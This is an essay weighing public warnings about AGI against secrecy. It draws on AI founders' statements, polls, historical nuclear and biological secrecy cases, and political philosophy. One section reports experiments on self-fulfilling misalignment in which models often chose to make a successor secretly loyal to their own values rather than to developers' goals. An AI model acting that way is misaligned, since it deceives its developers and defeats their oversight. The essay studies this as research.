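Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the alignment research group Orthogonal, has briefly made the case for silence. People who hear a warning about AGI learn that AI will be very powerful, which scares some of them and leads others to build it. Leake thinks, without being sure, that the builders do more damage than the scared people can prevent. One strong enough builder could kill everyone, so people who want to prevent this have to stop every builder.

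Leake also argues that if nobody informs the public, the people who realise how powerful AI could become will mostly be those who chose to think hard about it, and Leake expects them to be more reasonable than average. Leake therefore criticises OpenAI most for turning its GPT models into a popular product and setting off a public frenzy. Leake would have objected less if OpenAI had built the models and kept them inside the company.

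Something similar has happened with biological weapons. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote the group's military chief a memo about chemical and biological weapons. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. Al-Zawahiri wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make.

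This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, since the facts were already in libraries and al-Qaeda learned from the warnings which ones to look up. But a group that wants a weapon may still be far from able to make one. Al-Qaeda set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan and never carried out a biological attack. Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, which is why biologists publicly warned in 2024 about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made from mirror-image molecules.

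The harm from one more AGI builder depends on how many there already are. Suppose each builder independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A warning that creates the first builder raises the danger from zero to 10%. With ten builders already at work, the danger is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and an eleventh raises it to about 69%.

If the same warning also persuades governments to pass rules that halve each builder's chance of disaster, the danger with eleven builders falls to about 43%, well below where it started. With only one builder, the danger is still 5%, which is worse than having no builders. These numbers are invented, and real laboratories may share the same mistakes, so their risks may be less independent. Still, a warning that was harmful when nobody was trying to build AGI could be useful once many companies are.

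### What the founders said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that warnings helped start the race to build AGI. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

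The part about DeepMind fits other accounts. Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, used to run a conference called the Singularity Summit. Around the time of the 2010 summit, DeepMind's founders got to know Peter Thiel, an investor who was then one of the institute's donors. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

Altman's writing from 2015 shows how a warning could lead to a company. In February he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Elon Musk had recommended on Twitter the year before. In May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google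 to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December.

Altman therefore fits both of Leake's hearers. He believed that AI was dangerous, and this was partly why he built it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, gives a similar justification, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. A clearer warning wouldn't necessarily have deterred these founders, because they doubted that anyone could prevent AGI and trusted themselves more than their rivals.

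Their example also counts against Leake's hope that a little-known idea will stay among reasonable people. Fortune (2025) reported Altman saying that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014" and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. The few people who knew the risk arguments then had gone looking for them. Some became alignment researchers, but others had the money and ambition to start a laboratory.

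How much the warnings sped up AI development is harder to estimate. Altman's post was partly a tease, since he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. AI was also advancing for other reasons. Ilya Sutskever, whom Altman recruited as chief scientist, had already helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers in 2012 that large neural networks worked. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017.

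Somebody would probably have tried to build AGI even if Yudkowsky had never written about it. The founders' statements are good evidence that warnings affected who led the race and when some of them entered it, but much weaker evidence that silence would have prevented a race. Silence would also have delayed alignment research, because many of the first alignment researchers came to the subject through the same warnings.

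### Why tell everyone?

If the builders already know the argument and won't stop, only somebody with power over all of them can stop them. In a democracy, this probably means a law, and a law that costs a rich industry a lot of money needs support from voters who understand why it exists. Dath ilan's closed assembly could impose a policy on the whole world without informing voters, but no parliament on Earth can do that.

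People who work on AI policy disagree about how much of their work has to be public. In one online discussion, a funder of AI safety work encouraged people who expect extinction to say so loudly and repeatedly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he credited most of the concrete progress so far to dozens of people who had spent years working mostly behind the scenes. His examples of progress included export controls on advanced chips and government institutes that test AI models. He added that many of those people had read about the risks years earlier.

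Another participant guessed, without much confidence, that this quiet work had done more harm than good. He argued that people who couldn't talk about their real motive had to attach the danger of extinction to more familiar political issues. His main example was President Biden's executive order on AI, which he thought had made extinction risk look like one party's concern by mixing it with short-term problems. When the other party took power, the policies lost their political support.

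Concern has become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The executive order therefore doesn't seem to have made many conservatives less concerned, though it might have stopped their concern from growing as the liberals' did.

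Secret lobbying would also have to overcome a good deal of suspicion. In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If they learned that those leaders had been privately discussing human extinction with officials, many would probably suspect a plan to keep competitors out and be less likely to believe the warning, even if it was true.

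The same poll suggests that most people who worry about AI want to restrain it. In it, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Leake could still worry about the rare person whom a warning inspires to build AGI, but most of the public would oppose that person's efforts.

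Understanding a danger doesn't always lead people to act on it, though. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June 2026. 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. 25% expected extinction but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, so they were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority.

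### Yudkowsky's own campaign

Yudkowsky warns the public about AGI, although the Keepers he invented keep its danger secret. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that this was far too little. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He said countries should track the chips used for such training and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

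Many of the loudest replies accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and some wrongly claimed he wanted to use nuclear weapons. He had written that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban. But the article also reached people who had never heard the argument, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers whose title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states its conclusion.

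In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky comes closest to explaining the difference from dath ilan. He had spent twenty years trying to get people in the AI industry to take the danger seriously. Friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they said that maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him a "tiny flash of hope", because it struck him as saner than anything he had heard from the industry. By 2023, he had come to expect the public to handle the knowledge better than the people who already think about AI, which is the opposite of what Leake expects.

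In 2021 Yudkowsky still wanted closed projects for some alignment research, so he mainly treats the risk arguments differently on Earth. Dath ilan's silence about them protects a halt that Governance already enforces. Earth has no such halt, and if everyone who feared AGI stopped talking about it, the laboratories would carry on with fewer people watching them.

This reasoning defends Yudkowsky's warnings in 2023 better than his warnings in 2005. In 2005 hardly anyone was trying to build AGI, so a new builder could add a lot of danger, and there was no industry for voters to restrain. Yudkowsky could answer that alignment might take decades and somebody had to recruit the researchers. But by the standards of dath ilan, his fictional world, he would have taken the idea to the Keepers, who had no equivalent on Earth.

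### How do readers react?

Another objection to warnings about extinction is that they distract people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fearmongering. If warnings do distract people this way, they could do damage even without inspiring anyone to build AGI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York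 Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently make people care less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

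This is good evidence about individual readers, at least shortly after they see a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a regulator that spends money on one risk has less for others, while a person can more easily worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

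The experiments also can't test Leake's argument, which is about very unusual readers. If one reader in a million would go on to start an AI company, a sample of 10,800 people would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A few founders' emails are therefore more informative about that part of the argument than a large survey.

Research on disasters gives little support to the fear of public panic that has often led officials to keep quiet about dangers. Since the 1950s, sociologists such as Enrico Quarantelli have interviewed survivors of fires, explosions and other disasters and found that people rarely stampede. More often, they help each other, or carry on with what they were doing because they don't believe the alarm.

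In a direct test reported in 1991, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime ran five evacuation drills at an underground station in Newcastle upon Tyne and gave passengers different amounts of information. When only an alarm bell rang, many passengers were slow to leave or stayed where they were, and the drill lasted almost fifteen minutes. When announcements told people what was wrong and where to go, they cleared the station in under six minutes.

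A warning about AGI differs in that it concerns events that may be years away and there is no obvious exit. It might cause despair or indifference, which a drill wouldn't reveal. Quarantelli also found that people are most likely to panic when they think their way out is about to close. That may describe AI companies better than the public, because each company can believe it has only a short time to get ahead of someone less careful.

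### Warnings that AI models read

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including plots of films about murderous computers and researchers' accounts of how an AI system might deceive its makers. A model trained on enough of this text might learn that AI systems typically behave badly, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If it happens, a warning could increase the danger even if no person acts on it.

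Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, as well as text about evil machines in fiction. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

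The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and offered it two actions. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read story about how developers might lose control of AI. The question put the model in charge of designing its successor. The model could give the successor the goals its developers had specified, or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column but not those in the second.

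| What the model read | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected these models. But the filter removed almost everything about AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm came from serious warnings and how much from science fiction. Adding stories about misaligned AI had little effect, and that effect didn't carry over to the textbook questions. Adding examples of AI behaving well helped far more than filtering did. The filtered model chose the misaligned action more than three times as often as the model trained on those examples. A model trained in dath ilan, where people hardly write about AI, would presumably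 resemble the filtered one.

Tice and colleagues then trained their models further, as companies do before release, and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on examples of good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's earlier training included many examples of it.

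All of these models were small by current standards, and they answered multiple-choice questions. A model may act differently than its answers suggest when it has real tools and a long task.

The good examples may also be less reliable than these figures suggest. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last tenth of this training, a stage called midtraining, gave most of the benefit. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tried midtraining on several other models under conditions closer to those at a real company. The benefits spread inconsistently to behaviour that the examples hadn't demonstrated, and a small amount of conflicting data later in training could override them. The researchers ran most of these tests only once, and a better method might give stronger results.

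Neither result gives authors much reason to stop writing about misaligned AI. A developer who worries about a warning can leave it out of the training data or add better examples, and people can still read it. A little later training may also undo the effect of frightening examples, if it can undo the effect of good ones.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

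More senior people than Coxon had said much the same before and attracted far less attention. Lichtenberg (2026) compares the view counts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post, which warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. These figures count how often the posts were displayed, which is a poor measure of how many people they persuaded.

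Critics often suspect that such warnings are advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports their charge that AI companies exaggerate their products' power to raise their own value and to attract regulation that would protect them from competitors. The charge fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He did still own shares in OpenAI, however.

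His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the companies as trapped, because each thinks that if it stopped alone, the least worried competitor would take the lead. Altman reasoned the same way in 2015, but now several companies are already in the race. People who reason this way can fully accept a warning and keep building, so further warnings can change what they do mainly by persuading governments to restrain all the companies together.

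Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the attention Coxon received. One is that Americans had already turned against the industry over data centres. Most polls found majorities against building them nearby, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. The other is an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it themselves. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

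It isn't evidence that he changed many minds, either. The Quinnipiac University Poll published its 73% figure three weeks after his post, but its release includes no earlier result for the same question. In the same poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov had found concern about extinction rising in 2025, long before he resigned. Repeating the June question about voters' most important issues would show more about his influence than the number of views does.

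Nobody measured whether the post made anyone want to build AGI. It probably persuaded few to start, since large companies and major governments had been hearing about AGI for years. The more worrying possibility is that it convinced a government already interested in AI that the technology would be decisive, which no opinion poll would detect.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone was supposed to do. The Newcastle drills suggest that this matters, because passengers left fastest when someone told them where to go. Politicians soon proposed different responses. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models.

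## How have earlier scientific secrets fared?

Physicists and biologists have been deciding whether to hide dangerous discoveries since long before AI companies existed. Some of their decisions are old enough that we can judge them by their results.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more atoms, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Britain's leading physicists received this coolly. They thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then. They also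 found secrecy alien to science.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom. He wanted to keep further progress from the Nazis. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, which he called remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

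Szilard had no job and had to persuade laboratories one at a time, whereas his counterpart in dath ilan went to the Keepers first.

Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris mattered most. Szilard wrote to him in February that a cable asking for secrecy might follow. Weeks passed without one, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Fermi disliked the delay but had agreed to go along with the majority.

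Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. So on 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to protect their claim to have been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

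Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that if a rival published first, he would lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. He also doubted that anyone could keep the Germans from seeing manuscripts that were circulating in four countries. A misleading press release had added to his reluctance by suggesting that Americans had already announced the main result.

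The plan needed everyone's agreement, so one refusal ended it. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart found that their paper prompted scientists in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union to alert their governments.

### The graphite measurement

The second attempt went better, although the American government still wouldn't run it. In April 1940 an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor, but he also proposed to publish it unless the government acted.

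That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their result showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of his department, George Pegram, sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed secret.

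German scientists later made their own measurement and got it wrong, so they gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This case is the best evidence from the period that withholding a single number can work. But the German project had other problems, and a correct figure for graphite wouldn't have supplied the factories it needed. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway cites an estimate that the project employed about 1,000 people in all. He also says that its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, asked the armaments minister for only a very small sum in 1942.

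Secrecy still depended on each author seeing the danger. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they hadn't noticed its connection to bombs. Szilard had just persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the remaining steps. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the Berkeley paper.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his seat on a scientific committee to write to journal editors on his own initiative and ask them to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His committee passed the papers around by post, released the harmless ones and held the rest. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

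The scheme was voluntary, so an author could refuse to cooperate, but the public had no say in it. Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, so physicists gave up credit only temporarily. The editor of the *Physical Review* sent a group of withheld papers for publication in March 1946, although he expected some criticism for it (APS News, 2024).

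### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by anything. In 1942 he searched the American journals for new work on fission and found none. He concluded that the Americans must have a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. According to a passage that Ptak quotes on a bookseller's blog, the Americans' failure to respond to Flyorov's discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans had a secret project.

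Dath ilan's travellers also infer its secret from a silence, but only after they have left. Flyorov could make such an inference from inside the Soviet Union because he had back issues of the journals. They had published many papers on fission in 1939, so the gap afterwards was obvious. Breit's committee could only stop new papers, whereas the Great Screen also removes old ones.

Flyorov needed little detective work to notice the secrecy. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American science, and added that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that wasn't secret.

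His letter may not have changed much. According to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, it probably would not have made a difference by itself, because Stalin also had spies. Holloway says that a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. Since even a stolen report by excellent physicists went unused for nearly a year, a gap in a journal was unlikely to start an arms race by itself.

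American secrecy therefore probably helped to keep a useful figure from Germany, and failed to hide the project itself from the Soviet Union.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The hydrogen bomb is a cleaner measure of how long a secret can hold back a determined rival. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in the spring of 1951. Soviet physicists reached the same idea in early 1954, almost three years later, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). Spies had given them earlier American designs, but those didn't work. They also learned nothing of interest from the first American test of the new design, so they had to find it themselves.

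The design stayed secret from the public for much longer. In 1979 the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* was about to print an article by the activist Howard Morland, who had pieced the design together from public sources. The US government claimed the information was "born secret", meaning the law restricts facts about nuclear weapons from the moment they exist, even if somebody works them out without seeing a classified document.

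On 9 March a federal judge temporarily blocked the article after hearing from both sides (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Later that month he extended the ban. He acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrote that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia). He also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

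His reasoning fits the distinction between a capability insight and a risk argument. Citizens can argue about whether to build hydrogen bombs without a diagram of one. But the ban did hinder the debate, because Morland wanted partly to show that the official secret wasn't much of a secret. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent one week in public libraries and published a similar article. One of the magazine's representatives complained in a talk broadcast by MPR (1979) that the court order didn't even allow him to say whether the reporter had got it right.

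In a statement to the court, reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, several scientists also suggested that many competent scientists, in America or abroad, could reach Morland's conclusions from public documents.

In September a newspaper in Madison printed a computer programmer's letter about the bomb. The Justice Department dropped the case a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts to Suppress*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Morland's article came out in November and had far more readers than it would have had in March.

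So the secret got out, but this seems to have done little harm. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and anyone else would have needed a working fission bomb to set one off, along with rare materials and the industry to make them. Someone who learned a secret insight into making AI more capable might need only a large number of chips, which companies can buy.

The magazine was better able to object than a physicist's readers were in 1940. It knew what the government wanted to hide, could argue its case before a judge and had appealed. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on the ban.

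### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely spread between people. It had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, although mild cases may have gone uncounted. The US government had helped fund both teams.

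That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the general findings and leave out the mutations and methods. The board could not enforce this. The editors were willing to wait, but they wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health officials who needed them. Knowing the mutations could help them recognise a dangerous strain on a farm or in a market.

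The board had proposed a middle course between publishing and silence, but nobody built the system it required. Officials would have had to decide who in the world qualified for access, and to reconcile the arrangement with laws on exports and on public access to government records.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered a small group, mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in March, read revised versions of the papers and heard more about their benefits. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air hadn't died of it. This time the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.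 Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The attempt at secrecy delayed publication of the details by about half a year. It started too late to do much more, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011 and reviewers had copies of both papers. Meanwhile, newspapers around the world reported that a few mutations might turn bird flu into a pandemic strain, so someone seeking a weapon could have learned where to look just by following the dispute.

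Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. That is mildly reassuring, but few people have both the skill to make such a virus and the wish to release it, so one would expect a long period without misuse even if the details were dangerous.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it.

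In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning. They thought making such a bacterium was at least a decade away, and wanted nobody to try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped.

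Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria gave away an idea for a terrible weapon, which is an attention hazard like those that worry some AI researchers. But staying silent was also dangerous, because several laboratories were making mirror-image molecules or trying to build cells from scratch, for good reasons, and somebody might eventually have combined the two without knowing the risk. A private request to stop would have needed an explanation, and a vague one probably wouldn't have persuaded a scientist to abandon years of work. Nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, so the warning also reached people who might prevent one long before it could help anybody build one.

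In 2025 scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss the problem, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Researchers disagreed about how far the limits should go. Some wanted to keep working on mirror-image ribosomes, which would assemble mirror proteins, because the ribosomes could produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

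The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria decided on their own to publish, so they were subject to the unilateralist's curse, but publishing openly let critics answer them. It is too early to say whether the warning prevented anything, since nobody expected a mirror bacterium by now anyway. Better evidence of its effect is that people who had wanted to make one changed their minds. They had fairly little to lose, because chemists can make many useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. By contrast, an AI company that gave up AGI would give up the product it hopes to sell.

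### How many people can keep a secret?

Dath ilan has to keep a far larger group quiet than the few dozen physicists in the care of Breit's committee, and for generations rather than during a war. If each of *N* insiders has a small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak within *t* years is about 1 − e^(−*pNt*).

The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated *p* in 2016 from conspiracies that had been exposed, including the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million. Schneier reports in *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* that, under Grimes's model, a faked Moon landing would have been exposed within 3.7 years.

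If dath ilan's secret project has 200,000 insiders, only a tenth of the two million suggested earlier, and must stay secret for 50 years, that makes 10 million person-years. At Grimes's rate, the expected number of leaks is 40, and the chance of having none is e^(−40), which is effectively zero. The project would have an even chance of leaking within about ten months. For an even chance of staying secret for 50 years, *p* would have to be about 0.69 divided by 10 million, or 7 in 100 million, which is nearly 60 times lower than Grimes's figure. At his rate, a secret has at least an even chance of lasting 50 years only if no more than about 3,500 people know it.

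Grimes corrected his paper within weeks. His original equations were wrong when the number of conspirators changed over time, and could make the chance of exposure fall as conspirators died, which is impossible because a leaked secret stays leaked. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes this and doesn't change the results for groups of constant size, so the calculation above still holds if his value of *p* is right.

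That assumption is doubtful. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values he had put into the model "completely unsupportable". The main problem is that he could study only conspiracies that had been exposed. For example, ten secret projects might each have 1,000 members and a planned life of 25 years, with one leaking halfway through and the other nine never leaking. A researcher who knew only about the leak would count one exposure in 12,500 person-years, or 80 per million. Across all ten projects, the rate would be one in 237,500, or about 4 per million. The researcher's estimate would be 19 times too high, and nobody could correct it without knowing how many secrets were still safe.

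It is also hard to say who counts as an insider. Holloway gives an official figure of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet bomb project by 1951, but most of them mined uranium or worked in construction and didn't need to know how a bomb worked. Many of the miners were prisoners, and few of them were ever released. In the late 1940s American officials knew very little about the project's progress. They learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, because they had just finished a system for detecting distant explosions. Holloway thinks the test might otherwise have stayed secret. Large secrets can therefore last for years, at least under a police state.

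The formula leaves out people who were never told the secret. Flyorov, Morland and the reporter in the Milwaukee library were all outsiders, so perfect loyalty among the insiders wouldn't have stopped them. Dath ilan has a billion well-educated people. If one in a hundred million worked out the truth about AGI each year and wanted to tell everyone, the Keepers would have to find and persuade ten people a year before any of them spoke out.

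## Can people consent to a policy hidden from them?

Even if the Keepers kept the secret safe by finding all ten people every year and persuading them to keep quiet, ordinary citizens still wouldn't have agreed to the secrecy. Many philosophers think a government needs the consent of the people it governs, and people can't normally consent to something they have never heard of. Others have argued that rulers may sometimes hide the truth from people for everyone's good.

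### Kant and Rawls against hidden rules

In political philosophy, publicity is the requirement that those in power can openly state a policy and its reasons to the people it binds. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person acts on, is incompatible with publicity. In one of his examples, a large state plans to annex any small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this rule, the small states would unite against it and other powers would compete to take them. Kant took the need to hide the rule as a sign that it was unjust.

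A rule that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could safely announce that he would execute rebels, but that doesn't make the executions just. The test also allows some secrecy. The police can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia without ruining it, but they can announce that they sometimes raid criminals without warning.

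The result of Kant's test depends on how generally the rule is worded. "We will hide the possibility of thinking machines so that nobody builds one" defeats itself as soon as a Keeper says it in public. But dath ilan's citizens already believe something like "Keepers may hide ideas that are dangerous to know", and the Keepers can still hide things. Both sentences describe the same conduct, and Kant didn't explain which to test.

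The philosopher David Luban suggested considering why publicity would defeat the plan. Its failure counts against it if people would have morally good reasons to resist, but not if the only problem is that criminals would escape. In dath ilan, both kinds of failure are likely. If a reckless inventor heard about AGI and rushed to build it, that would not show that the secrecy had been unjust. But other citizens might reasonably object to so much surveillance and refuse to live under it. On Luban's version of the test, the secrecy is suspect to the extent that it protects the Keepers from such objections.

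John Rawls held that the basic principles of a just society must be public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing these principles without knowing what position they would have in the society. They have to choose principles that will still work when everybody knows them and knows that everybody else does, which excludes any principle that keeps society stable only while people misunderstand it. Rawls thought people needed to be able to keep their agreement after seeing how it worked in practice, and that openly fair institutions would support their self-respect. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he extended this requirement to the general beliefs about people and society that support the principles, so that nobody's loyalty would depend on an illusion.

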